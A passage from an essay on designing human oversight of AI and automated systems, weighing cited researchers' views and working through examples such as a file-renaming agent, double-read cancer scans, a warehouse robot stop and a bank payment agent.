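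The main disagreement is about how often a system should consult the human. Chiodo and colleagues want the law to require more real queries, whereas Mitchell and colleagues treat an expert's attention as scarce. The evidence on fatigue and repeated mistakes supports Mitchell and colleagues for routine work. Chiodo and colleagues have a better case when an early answer changes what the machine should do next, as when a loan officer explains a customer's parental leave before the model scores her income.

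Passi and Singh also want users to set limits before an agent starts. Yan's experiment suggests that giving users the option is not enough. An organisation may have to set firm defaults itself, such as forbidding an agent to read bank records, and let users request exceptions.

Monitoring reviewers may also reduce their independence. An officer who knows that the bank records every hesitation may be less willing to hold up a file. The bank could reduce this risk by using the records to judge the set-up rather than individual officers, but it would then have more difficulty identifying an officer who needs training.

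None of the three groups tested its recommendations as a package. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, Chiodo and colleagues' work is mainly theoretical, and Passi and Singh draw largely on fieldwork in one laboratory. Passi also co-wrote the position paper, so its agreement with Passi and Singh's work is not independent confirmation.

### Choosing a set-up for three tasks

**A reversible office task.** An agent has to rename 1,000 files in a shared folder. Suppose it gets five wrong, and each takes two minutes to fix when someone finds it. Checking every name at five seconds each would take 83 minutes and save ten minutes of repairs. The company should let the agent work in a holding area, have software confirm that no file has disappeared, and ask the user to look at a sample before accepting the batch. If she can edit the names, this is an endpoint action. The agent should have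 no access to email or payments, where mistakes would not be reversible.

A hospital wants AI to help find cancer in 1,000 scans, ten of which show it. If a doctor and the AI each find 80 percent of the cancers and wrongly flag 5 percent of the healthy patients, the doctor alone would find eight cancers and call back about 50 healthy people.

If a doctor and the machine judge each scan separately and a second doctor settles their disagreements, about 97 scans go to the second doctor. If she is as accurate as the first and everyone's mistakes are independent, the hospital finds about nine cancers and calls back only seven healthy people. Real mistakes overlap and disputed scans are harder than average, so the actual gain would be smaller. The hospital should first test this design on old scans with known outcomes. It should not deploy the design if the results are worse than its doctors already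 achieve, or if nobody has time to settle the disagreements.

If a worker steps within one metre of a warehouse robot's arm moving at two metres per second, someone has half a second to notice, decide and press an emergency stop button, which is too little to rely on. A sensor should cut the power automatically. Any worker should also be able to stop the arm without being penalised, using a separate button that does not depend on the robot's software. A person should check the area before the arm restarts.

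Trivial monitoring is enough for the worker at the button, although Chiodo and colleagues advise aiming for more where possible. It is enough only because the arm is safe when it stops. An infusion pump that stops may harm the patient, so it needs a safe fallback, such as a fixed dose and an alarm that brings a nurse. If a machine can cause serious harm faster than people can respond, and its makers cannot show that it reliably reaches a safe state by itself, nobody should deploy it for that task.

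The same answer can apply to ordinary office software. Suppose a bank's agent sends 10,000 payments a month that nobody can reverse. One in 2,000 is wrong, and each wrong payment costs £20,000. Without a reviewer, the five errors would cost £100,000 a month. A reviewer who catches 30 percent of them reduces the average loss to £70,000. If the agent saves the bank £50,000 a month after paying for the review, the bank loses £20,000 a month by using it. The bank should leave the agent switched off until it has tested the reviewer with planted errors and found that they catch more than half of the wrong payments, or until it finds a way to reverse payments.
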